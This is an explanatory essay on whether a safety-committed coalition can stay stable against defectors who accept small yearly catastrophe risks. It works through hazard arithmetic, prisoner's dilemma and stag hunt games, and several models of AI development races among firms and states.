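# Can a safety-committed coalition stay stable against defectors who accept a small yearly risk of catastrophe?

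## A cautious majority, a few risk-takers and a shared danger

Some technologies carry a small risk, each year that someone develops or runs them, of a disaster that would also harm people who had no part in them. The usual examples are engineered pathogens, nuclear arsenals and advanced artificial intelligence. Suppose most of the actors able to build such a technology (states, companies or looser groups) agree to avoid it or go slowly, but a few press on because they benefit from doing so. Those who hold back form a coalition, and those who take the risk are defectors, whether or not they ever promised to hold back. The question is whether the coalition can last, and whether it can get others to be careful without fighting them, lying to them or putting a single authority over everybody.

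Game theorists have studied related problems in whaling, arms races and climate change for decades, and AI has made this one pressing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, start from that episode and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They name a familiar obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

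### How a small yearly risk adds up

The yearly risk, or hazard rate, is the chance that the disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of what a pause in AI development would need, works with the same quantity by the month. A hazard of 1% a month, kept up for a year, comes to a probability of about 11%. (It falls a little short of 12% because the later months only matter if the earlier ones passed safely.)

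Small yearly risks add up over a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for a hundred years is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance of disaster within the century is roughly 10%. At 1% a year, it is 63%. If ten defectors each add 0.2% a year, any one of them acting alone would expose the world to an 18% chance of disaster per century, which some people might persuade themselves to accept. Together, the ten create a risk of 2% a year, or 87% per century.

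Adding up the risks this way assumes that each defector's risk is independent of the others'. If they all copied one design, the total risk might grow more slowly than the number of defectors.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the probability of surviving to some date is e raised to minus the sum of all the hazard up to that date. A yearly risk that never falls towards zero therefore makes disaster certain eventually. The average wait is 500 years at a risk of 0.2% a year and 50 years at 2%. They also cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 per year. If the disaster is extinction, a single defector who adds 0.2% a year, or one in 500, adds more than 1,700 times that natural risk.

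### Who bears the disaster

A defector that risks a shared catastrophe keeps the whole advantage of its gamble but bears only its own part of the loss, because the catastrophe harms cautious and reckless actors alike. If the catastrophe were private, harming only the actor that took the risk, the defector would bear the full loss and the others could learn from what happened.

However, people may take a risk to stay competitive even when only they would be hurt. Schelling (1973) opens *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with ice hockey players who went without helmets even after a stick injured one player's brain. Many believed a helmet would slow them down. One player thought it was foolish not to wear one, but went without because the others did. He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear a helmet.

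A shared danger also makes free riding possible, because a group can enjoy the safety that others provide without contributing to it. In Schelling's example, some shipowners club together to build a lighthouse, and the ones who paid nothing steer by it too. Similarly, if nine groups give up a lucrative technology, the tenth is safer whether or not it gives up anything, and nobody can exclude it from that safety. But unlike the shipowners who paid nothing, a tenth group that keeps the technology also adds to the danger for everyone.

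### Two games

Whether such a coalition is hopeless or merely fragile depends on which of two games its members are playing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can confess or keep quiet. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player ranks the outcomes in the same order: defecting (confessing) alone is best, then cooperating (keeping quiet) together, then defecting together, and cooperating alone is worst. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could do better by changing its own move while the other player's move stays the same.

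The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to stay if the other stays, because half a stag is better than a hare, and to leave if the other leaves. The game therefore has a good equilibrium and a poor one, and players stay in the poor one because they doubt each other, not because they are tempted to cheat. A penalty for cheating can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 for cheating a cooperator. A penalty of 3 for cheating a cooperator reduces the 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

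Schelling extended the dilemma to many players facing a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to join a "self-restraining coalition". Each player prefers to stay out but benefits when more of the others join. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest coalition whose members are better off than if everyone had defected, even if nobody else joins. Each member would still do better by quitting and free riding on the rest.

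He also distinguished good outcomes that sustain themselves once people expect them, as in the stag hunt, from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract, centralized choice, or some way to make each player's choice depend on everybody else's.

### The three excluded means

Schelling's list of remedies includes force and a central authority, and a coalition that renounces them gives up a lot. It also mostly loses contracts, since they need someone to enforce them. It can still use conditional choice, where each member holds back as long as the others do. This is easier when the parties meet repeatedly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player can then reward or punish what the other did before.

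The boundaries need some care, because a strict reading would rule out nearly everything and a loose one would rule out nothing.

War here includes any use of force against a defector, even sabotage or strikes that stop well short of invasion. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals in which the United States and China keep each other cooperative by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. A coalition that relies on such a threat relies on war, because the threat won't deter anyone for long unless someone is willing to carry it out. Refusing to trade, withholding components, shutting a defector out of a market and restarting one's own programme in reply do not count as war. They can hurt badly, but they are refusals to help or ordinary competition.

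Deception means getting others to hold back by making them believe something false. A coalition might exaggerate the danger, bluff about how much its inspectors can see, or sign a pledge while running a hidden programme. In a mild version that Schelling describes, a radio announcer exaggerates the danger on the roads after a blizzard, many people stay home, and the few who drive find the streets pleasantly empty. The exaggeration may even leave people better off than the truth would have, until they learn to discount the warnings. Keeping a technical secret is not deception. The rule applies only to the coalition. Defectors may well lie, so any worthwhile arrangement must work even if they do.

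Centralization means a single body can impose its decisions on every actor, including those outside the coalition. Treaty offices, shared inspectors and votes that bind only members, who can leave, do not meet this definition. Neither does a national government that regulates its own companies when the rival companies are abroad.

### Ten groups, worked through

Let ten equal groups share the world. Each cares about its own income, now and in all later years, and discounts the future at 5% a year, so that income a year away counts for about 5% less than income today. The disaster, if it comes, ends everyone's income for good. What a group can expect from now on, all added up, is its value:

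value = yearly income ÷ (5% + total yearly risk)

This is the standard formula for valuing a perpetual income, with the risk of catastrophe added to the discount rate. Income thirty years away counts for less because the group is impatient and because a catastrophe may leave nobody to collect it. Fudenberg and Koh discount their firms' profits in the same way.

Each of the ten groups starts with an income of 1. A group that defects earns 0.1 more, and every group loses 0.1 times the share of the other nine that defect. If all ten defect, the gains and losses cancel, and every income returns to 1. The only benefit of defecting is therefore getting ahead of the others. This assumption favors the case for caution, because a technology that made everyone richer would be harder to give up. Each defector adds 0.2% a year to the risk that all ten face.

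If all ten groups are cautious, each has a value of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. If one defects, its income rises to 1.1, the denominator rises to 0.052, and its value rises to 21.2. The other nine fall to 19.0 each. The defector gains a little over 1, while the others lose nearly 9 in total, mostly because of the added risk. If the others then defect too, income returns to 1, the yearly risk reaches 2%, and each group's value falls to 1 ÷ 0.07, or 14.3.

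The left half of the table shows that the next group does better by defecting, however many others already have, so no group that defects is miscalculating. The right half repeats the calculation with defectors who each add a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe.

| Others already defecting | Stay cautious (0.2% per defector) | Defect (0.2% per defector) | Stay cautious (1% per defector) | Defect (1% per defector) |
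|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00 | 21.15 | 20.00 | 18.33 |
| Four | 16.48 | 17.59 | 10.62 | 10.56 |
| Five | 15.74 | 16.85 | 9.44 | 9.49 |
| Nine | 13.24 | 14.29 | 6.43 | 6.67 |

At a yearly risk of 0.2%, the groups face a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Schelling's k, the smallest number of cooperators who do better than they would if everyone defected, is 3. If three groups hold back while the other seven defect, the three get 14.4 each, slightly more than the 14.3 they would get if all ten defected. But any one of the three could get 15.5 by defecting.

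The first defection is no longer worthwhile once the risk it adds, x, exceeds 0.5% a year. The lone defector compares 1.1 ÷ (0.05 + x) with 1 ÷ 0.05, and the two are equal when 0.05 + x = 1.1 × 0.05, so x = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This threshold is the proportional gain in income times the discount rate. A group that raises its income by 10% breaks even if the rate at which it discounts its future also rises by 10%, from 5% to 5.5% a year.

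The threshold depends on how patient the groups are. If they discounted the future at 1% a year, it would be 0.1%, and the defector who adds 0.2% would do better to remain cautious. The threshold also depends on the background danger. The example treats an all-cautious world as perfectly safe, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that this is wrong if any risky technology already exists. They add that further development may then lower the risk. Even leaving that possibility aside, a background danger of 1% a year would raise the threshold from 0.5% to 0.6%, because groups with less future to lose are more willing to risk it.

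By the same logic, once m of the other nine have defected, a remaining member gains by leaving if x × (1 − m/9) is below 0.5%. At 1% per defector, a lone defector loses, so an unbroken coalition holds. It also survives four defections, because the remaining six do slightly better by staying. After five, each remaining member gains by leaving, and every departure increases the next member's gain from doing the same. (At exactly five, the defectors would also gain by returning, so the outcome depends on who moves first.) The larger risk has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The threshold for collapse rises to seven defections at 2% per defector and nine at 5%.

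The coalition can still break. If all the other groups defect, no level of risk makes it worthwhile for the last one to stay cautious. With ten groups, the last defection multiplies the yearly danger by at most ten ninths, and it raises the defector's income by the same factor, from 0.9 to 1. A prize of 10% is exactly the threshold for ten groups. If the prize were 5%, a large enough risk would keep even the last group cautious. Within this model, staying cautious alone is never worthwhile when the prize, as a share of income, is at least one divided by the number of groups. More groups therefore make the problem worse, since with a hundred of them a prize of 1% is enough.

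### Two meanings of "stable"

A coalition may be stable in the sense that no member would gain by leaving. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, makes this part of the definition of a self-enforcing treaty, under which no country wants to join or leave given what the others have decided. In another sense, taken from biology, a coalition is stable if a rare defector cannot spread. In evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, players with higher payoffs multiply faster. For firms and states, multiplying would mean growing, attracting investment or being imitated.

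When the disaster is shared, a coalition can be stable in the first sense but not the second. At 1% risk per defector, a lone defector from the coalition of ten falls from 20 to 18.3, so it loses by defecting. But its cautious neighbours fall further, to 16.5, which leaves the defector ahead of them. Raising the risk doesn't change this, because a shared disaster shortens all ten futures equally and the defector still has the higher income. If the disaster hit only the defector, the neighbours would keep 19.8 and the defector would trail them. At that level of risk, caution would then be the better choice whatever the others did.

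So a real coalition's stability depends a good deal on whether its members want to be better off or to be ahead of the others, and we can't determine which from the arithmetic.

### Why small risks are the hard case

In the example, a coalition has more trouble with less dangerous technologies. If each user of a technology adds 1% to the yearly risk of disaster, each group has reason to hold back, provided that enough of the others do. If each user adds 0.2%, the risk is too small to deter any group, yet ten users make disaster within a century very likely. The worst outcome occurs just under the threshold at which groups would hold back. Ten defectors adding slightly less than 0.5% each bring the yearly risk close to 5%, which makes disaster within the century all but certain, and every group loses about half its value even though each gained by its own choice to defect.

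Barrett reaches a similar conclusion about climate change. If countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, and crossing it would cost far more than avoiding it, then avoiding it is an equilibrium, and a treaty only has to coordinate them. If they are unsure where the threshold is, each country's emissions only slightly raise the probability of crossing it, and the prisoner's dilemma normally returns. A small yearly risk resembles the uncertain threshold because there is no known point at which catastrophe begins, and no single defector can be sure of being the one to cause it.

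Researchers and advocates have proposed five broad answers. The most pessimistic is that groups that accept the risk outgrow those that refuse it, so the coalition shrinks whatever its members want. A more hopeful view is that fear of a shared disaster is enough to restrain rivals, at least when the danger is large. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. Others argue that restraint lasts while members can detect a secret advance and respond before it becomes decisive, within what Gan calls the response window. Research on the size of treaties suggests that members must receive benefits denied to outsiders, such as trade or access to technology. The fifth view is that only force or a central authority can enforce caution, so a coalition that has renounced both can protect itself only until someone challenges it.

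## The view that caution loses to competition

If groups that take the risk outgrow those that refuse it, it hardly matters whether caution is wise. The outcome depends on how fast the risk-taking groups grow and whether a disaster stops them first.

Evolutionary game theory is the usual tool for studying whether caution loses to competition. Each player follows a fixed rule of behaviour and may not calculate a best move at all, unlike players in ordinary game theory. Rules that earn more become more common, and what a rule earns depends on how many others follow it. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) dates the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to analyse contests between animals.

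### Safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race for AI as a contest between pairs of developers. Each pair races through W rounds of work towards a prize, which stands for supremacy in some field of AI. Each round also brings a little income from products. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and work s times as fast, so with s = 1.5 they need only two-thirds as many rounds. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and two that finish together split it. But an unsafe developer has a probability p of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned.

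When the prize is large and close, the income along the way makes almost no difference, so four payoffs describe the whole game. Each payoff is a developer's average earnings per round, measured in units of the full prize divided by W rounds. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one earns s because it collects the prize in fewer rounds, but it keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
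|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | (1 − p) × s | (1 − p) × s/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 is more than (1 − p) × s/2, which means p must be above 1 − 1/s, or 33% when s is 1.5.

Whether safety spreads depends on how safe and unsafe developers' earnings compare. From time to time a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other's behaviour. Very occasionally, a developer changes its behaviour at random. Suppose half the population is safe and half unsafe. A safe developer earns 1/2 from half its races and nothing from the rest, an average of 1/4. An unsafe one averages (1 − p) × 3s/4. Safe developers earn more only if (1 − p) × 3s is below 1, so p has to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% when s is 1.5. In a large population, the same comparison determines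 which behaviour is more likely to spread from a single developer and replace the other.

Unsafe development therefore spreads when the risk is between 33% and 78%, even though every developer would earn more if all of them were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. At a risk of 60%, each developer earns 0.5 if all are safe and 0.3 if all are unsafe. But when half are safe and half are unsafe, the unsafe developers average 0.45 and the safe ones 0.25. With the prize and the strength of imitation that Han and colleagues chose for this case, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one will switch nearly nine times in ten.

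The dilemma zone contains both of the games described earlier. Up to a risk of 67%, an unsafe developer does better whatever its rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. From 67% to 78%, the race is a stag hunt, in which no developer gains by being the first to abandon safety. The population still ends up unsafe most of the time, because it takes fewer chance switches to move it from safe to unsafe development than to move it back.

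Han and colleagues include a conditional defence, in which developers start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. When the prize is close, this doesn't shift either cutoff, because the unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round that the conditional developer never makes up. When the prize is distant and the income from each round matters more, safe and conditional developers take over at the same 60% risk. Imitation can then make the population too cautious by the model's standards. At low risks it tends to stay safe, although everyone in it would earn more by going faster.

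More competitors widen the dilemma zone. In a race among N teams, the first cutoff stays at 1 − 1/s, but the second rises to 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. With five teams the zone runs from 33% to 94%, and by the same formula it reaches 98% with ten. A single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a bigger race is more likely to include one.

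It also matters who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same race on networks. When every developer had the same number of rivals, as on a square grid, almost nothing changed. When a few developers had many connections and most had only a few, unsafe development became much less common at nearly all the speeds and risks they tried. That is somewhat encouraging for an industry with a handful of dominant firms, and they suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by concentrating on a minority of it. (Han has also added voluntary agreements, with penalties for breaking them, and finds that these can bring back the safe outcome.)

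Pessimists cannot apply the 78% figure directly, because the disaster in this model mostly ruins the developer that skipped the precautions. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the safe rival loses some or all of its earnings too. When the prize is close, the cutoffs do not change, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. Even in this version, the disaster does not affect developers in other races.

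A disaster that struck the entire population would reduce everyone's expected earnings by the same proportion. Imitation would then depend on comparing 1/4 with 3s/4, and unsafe developers would be ahead at any level of risk. So the model's upper cutoff exists because the danger falls more heavily on those who cause it. Nothing else in the model restrains unsafe developers when the prize is close.

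The risks in the model are also much larger than a fraction of a percent a year, even though p covers the whole race. If a race took ten years, a total risk of 33% would mean about 4% a year, and 78% would mean about 14%. Han and colleagues place risks below 33% in an "innovation zone", where everyone does better if everyone is unsafe. But "everyone" here means the developers, who lose only their earnings in a disaster. Counting the harm to other people would lower the 33% cutoff and leave the 78% cutoff where it is, so the dilemma zone between them would extend down towards the small risks that concern a cautious coalition.

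### Which disasters remove risk-takers

Over a longer period, it is easier to model two populations, one cautious and one of defectors, than a race. The defectors grow some number of percentage points faster each year, and each year there is some chance of disaster. How the defectors fare depends on whom the disaster strikes.

If a catastrophe ruins defectors one at a time and independently, the losses average out across the group. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* makes the same point about risks to individuals who carry a particular gene, when there are many carriers. A 0.5% yearly chance of ruin therefore costs the defectors, as a group, about half a point of growth a year. If defecting adds one point of growth, they would still outgrow the cautious by about half a point a year. Separate disasters eliminate risk-takers only if the losses outweigh the extra growth. *An Evolutionary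 Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* notes that the chance of every individual having bad luck becomes vanishingly small as the population grows, so there will almost always be some lucky defectors for others to envy.

Now suppose that one disaster strikes all the defectors together and spares the cautious, perhaps because every defector relied on the same faulty design. Growth multiplies from year to year, so one year in which the defectors lose everything cancels all their earlier gains. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* describes this result as a "profound intolerance for zeros". The appropriate measure of growth over many years is the geometric mean, found by multiplying the growth factors for n years and taking the nth root. A population that grows by 10% in 199 years out of 200 and falls to nothing in the other has an ordinary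 average growth factor of 1.09 but a geometric mean of zero.

Even a partial disaster does more damage when it hits all the defectors at once. Suppose defectors face a 0.5% chance each year of losing 90% of their wealth. If they run this risk independently, it lowers their growth by 0.45 percentage points a year. If it hits them all together, it lowers their growth by about 1.15 points, because they need a tenfold increase to recover from a 90% loss. Defectors who would otherwise grow one point a year faster than the coalition would win in the first case and slowly lose in the second.

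Gamblers know this arithmetic as the Kelly criterion, a rule for staking only part of one's money on a favourable bet so that a bad run doesn't take all of it. Biologists use the term bet-hedging for a similar idea. When the same shock can hit a whole population, the populations that last are those whose members behave differently from one another, so that some survive. A world with a cautious coalition is hedged in this sense, and the cautious would inherit everything if the disaster spared them.

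A 0.5% yearly risk takes 200 years on average to produce a disaster, and the defectors could be dominant long before that. The people in charge also don't have to care about geometric means. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that an investor should maximise the geometric mean only if they have one very specific attitude to risk. A politician who expects five more years in office may not care much about the country's growth over two centuries.

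A shared disaster is worse for the cautious than either of these. As with the ten groups, everyone loses the same proportion, so the defectors keep gaining until the disaster happens and are still ahead afterward.

### How long defectors would need

If defectors start with 1% of the world's wealth, the cautious have 99 times as much. If the defectors' wealth grows faster by g a year, they draw level after ln(99) ÷ g years, or about 4.6 ÷ g. That takes about 460 years with an advantage of one percentage point and 46 years with ten. If the world faces a shared 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, its chance of surviving that long is 10% in the first case and 79% in the second.

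| Growth advantage | Years until defectors hold half | World survives that long at 0.1% a year | At 0.5% a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 460 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2 points | 230 | 79% | 32% | 1% |
| 5 points | 92 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 10 points | 46 | 96% | 79% | 40% |

These figures are based on a constant yearly risk. If the risk instead grew in proportion to the defectors' share of the world's wealth, reaching 0.5% when they held half, they would be more likely to get to that point without a catastrophe. The chance would be 51% with a one-point advantage and 93% with a ten-point advantage, because their share would be small for most of that time. But the risk would still be rising when they reached half.

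The cautious coalition can't win by waiting. If defectors grow quickly, the coalition becomes a minority within a lifetime or so. If they grow slowly, a disaster may well come first, and it would harm the coalition as well as the defectors.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the growth advantage compounds. In the earlier example of ten groups, defecting raised a group's income by 10%, but only once. Without further gains, defectors who started with 1% of the wealth would end up with 1.1% and stay there. To take over, they have to turn each gain into a further gain the next year, or persuade others to copy them. Gains from AI could plausibly compound, since a system that speeds up research can help build its successor, but a stockpile of engineered pathogens doesn't make anyone's economy grow faster. The calculation also assumes that the coalition does nothing in response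 and keeps trading with the defectors as if they were no threat.

### When the shared loss cancels

Another argument for pessimism doesn't depend on a slow takeover. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers the last stage of a race between two rivals to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the mental work people can. Each rival must either deploy its system now or let the other go first.

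Suppose two rivals can each deploy a system that is worth 50 to whoever deploys it. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 90% chance that the system is safe. If it isn't safe, both rivals lose 1,000. The one that goes first can expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10, which is −65. The one that holds back gains nothing but still faces the 10% chance of losing 1,000, so it can expect −100. Each would therefore rather go first, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

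In general, let V be the value of the system, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, D the loss that each side suffers in a disaster, and S the follower's share of the prize. Then:

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Leading beats following when V is above I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. With the numbers above and no share for the follower, that threshold is about 11. V would have to be above 122 for the leader to gain anything by deploying, and above 233 for the two rivals together to gain.

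Tan calls the range from 11 to 122 the "suicide region" because within it each side rushes to deploy despite an expected loss. A bigger disaster widens the region. If D doubles to 2,000, the lower limit stays at 11 and the upper limit rises to 233. Nobody deploys any sooner, but more of the deployments carry an expected loss. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. The damage from a war then counts only against striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

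Fear of disaster can speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Say a developer believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%. Going first reduces its expected loss from 200 to 100, and Tan calls this gain of 100 the "saviour premium". The premium is much larger than the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if its system had no commercial value. The premium also grows with D, the loss from a disaster. In a coalition committed to safety, the members who worry most about disaster and trust their rivals least therefore have the strongest reason to defect.

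All of this depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway. If neither deployed, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than −65 or −100. So at these values the rivals are in a stag hunt, and they race because neither expects the other to hold back. The model also leaves out the benefit of waiting longer. Tan assumes that safety research steadily improves the odds, but the leader and the follower face the same odds at the moment of decision.

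Tan argues that the race is already under way, so a player should treat its rival's acceleration as a given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in a model for the RAND Corporation, where mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to the fact that their players have not started racing yet. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the loss from a disaster doesn't cancel out either, because each firm's speed affects whether the danger arises, and slowing down can make both firms safer. Tan's model is therefore useful for showing how two rivals behave once each expects the other to accelerate, but it assumes the acceleration that a coalition would try to prevent.

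Tan proposes two ways to make the loss affect the leader's decision again. One is a penalty that falls only on the leader if its system turns out to be unsafe, so it can't cancel out. To raise the threshold for deployment to the level that is best for the two rivals together, the penalty has to be 2D, the sum of both sides' losses, because neither loss would otherwise affect the decision.

Nobody could collect such a penalty after the disaster, so Tan would have developers put up the money beforehand, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan concedes that no company or state could afford 2D when D is global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still do some good. The figure of 2D is for a penalty that the developer pays only if its system fails. A deposit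 that it was certain to lose by deploying without certification would need to be only 2(1 − π)D, or 200 in the example instead of 2,000. But somebody must hold the money and have the power to keep it, and a defector that never joined the scheme would have nothing on deposit.

The other remedy is to share the prize. As the follower's share rises, coming second matters less, and with an equal split nobody gains by going first. The follower's share that raises the threshold to the best level for both is (1 − π)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π)D). This is about 48% in the example and approaches half as the disaster gets worse. Tan cites the windfall clause, a proposal for redistributing the exceptional profits that advanced AI might bring. Sharing the prize seems to suit a coalition without a central authority better, since rivals could promise it to each other. But Tan also assumes that the winner will dominate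 the loser economically and militarily, which would leave the loser unable to enforce that promise.

### What survives long competition

Over long periods, competition might change what the competitors want. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unchecked evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of life while gradually eliminating everything that people value. Beings that spend time on play, art or friendship have less left for acquiring resources, and unless these pursuits bring in as much as they use up, beings without them will take over. Bostrom thought that in some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Caution about a shared danger is similar to play and art, because the cautious group gives something up and gains no lead over its neighbours.

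Philosophers who share this worry distinguish arms races from competition with actors that want growth for its own sake. In an arms race both sides would rather spend less, so they have something to agree about even if they don't trust each other. An actor that wants growth for its own sake is harder to deal with, because it doesn't want a quieter world and will give up nothing for one. Most of the defectors in the models above are like the rivals in an arms race, in that they would be happy to have the income without the danger. But if risk-takers do outgrow everyone else, those who mind the danger least will grow fastest, and later generations of defectors may be harder to bargain with than the first. A coalition that has renounced force and deception is also at a disadvantage against rivals that are free to use them. Preventing actors that want growth for its own sake from arising at all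 would require so much control over everyone that it could end in tyranny or stagnation.

Beren Millidge, in a keynote at a workshop on life after human-level AI in December 2025, disputed the premise that fierce competition leaves only growth-seekers. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has displaced the rest. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, all the others benefit from specialising in countering it, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to political coalitions that form against whoever is getting too strong. If it applied to defectors, their growth advantage would shrink as they spread instead of staying at one point or ten, and the numbers of years in the table above would be too low.

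Millidge also argues that competition produced human kindness and fairness. People are stronger as a group when they cooperate than when they fight each other, so groups developed ways to keep cooperation going, including anger at cheats. This works only when the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from dealing with one another, remember who did what, and can communicate and police defectors. Millidge thinks AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do, because they could have better memories and might be able to inspect each other's thoughts.

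One commenter on the talk replied that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that other animals had fared much worse. Another denied that any natural force systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed with the second commenter. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness in the right circumstances, and he accepted that cooperation among AI systems might not include humans.

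The conditions fit theft and betrayal better than they fit a rare shared disaster. People have had countless chances to learn which of their neighbours cheat, and groups that tolerated cheats lost out to groups that didn't. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, there is about an even chance that no catastrophe will happen for 139 years, and when one does, there may be no survivors to learn from it. Groups that punish risk-taking gain no advantage over other groups by preventing a disaster, since the others escape it too. They would have to decide to treat taking the risk as cheating before it had hurt anyone.

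They might still be strong enough to act on that decision. Millidge points out that being more powerful than any other actor is far from being more powerful than all of them combined. A defector with a tenth of the world's wealth might be the richest single actor, but the holders of the other nine-tenths could together penalize it in ways that none of them could alone. A defector that started with 1% would take about 240 years to reach even a tenth if it grew one percentage point a year faster than the rest, and 24 years if it grew ten points faster.

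## The view that fear of a shared disaster is enough to hold rivals back

Rivals who can see each other may adjust to each other's behaviour. If slowing down leads the other side to slow down too, and speeding up starts a race that endangers both, fear of the disaster might restrain them without a treaty or a penalty. The pessimistic models mostly assume instead that the rival will press ahead whatever anyone else does, so holding back achieves nothing.

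*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two heads of AI companies who see their situation in roughly this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two such firms could restrain each other without an enforceable agreement.

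### A race against a moving threshold

Two firms each choose a speed, from zero (a pause) to one (as fast as possible), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability grows faster at higher speeds, and a firm that pauses keeps what it has built. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing at speed g, the same speed as the threshold.

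The danger depends only on the more advanced firm. While that firm is at or below the safety threshold, there is no risk. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard may rise as the firm moves further past the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because a system that is already too capable stays dangerous until the threshold rises to its level.

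Each unit of capability a firm adds raises its own profits by α, and each unit its rival adds lowers them by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so only the danger gives them a reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh use an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3. These are rates per arbitrary unit of time. If the unit is ten years, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% a year when both pace, and both firms discount the future at 30% a year.

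### Three levels of danger

Suppose that both firms start at the threshold and that the hazard beyond it is constant. For each unit of current profit, the two courses are worth:

both pace forever: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

both race forever: 1 ÷ (r + hazard − (α − β))

As with the ten groups, the hazard works like extra impatience. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits, which is 0.5 in the example, or five percentage points a year. A hazard of 5% a year offsets that. If the hazard is below 5%, pacing cannot last, because a firm that starts racing alone does at least as well as in a joint race, however its rival responds.

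The other cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If the firm slows down alone, it gives up all the growth from its own capability, (1 − g)α, while its rival's progress still hurts it. That comes to 1.0 in the example, or ten points a year. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival also slows down.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
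|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

If the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to the firm. In their example, the yearly hazard starts at zero and climbs by about 3.2 percentage points with each year of racing. For these firms, that is equivalent to a constant 9% a year. More patient firms would give more weight to the dangerous later years, so their effective hazard would be higher. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because firms gain less by racing ahead of it. If g were 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2% a year.

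At an effective hazard as small as 0.2% a year, pacing can last only if racing adds no more than 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of both firms' profits. A technology worth racing for would probably add more. In that case, both firms would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement, so the race doesn't result from distrust.

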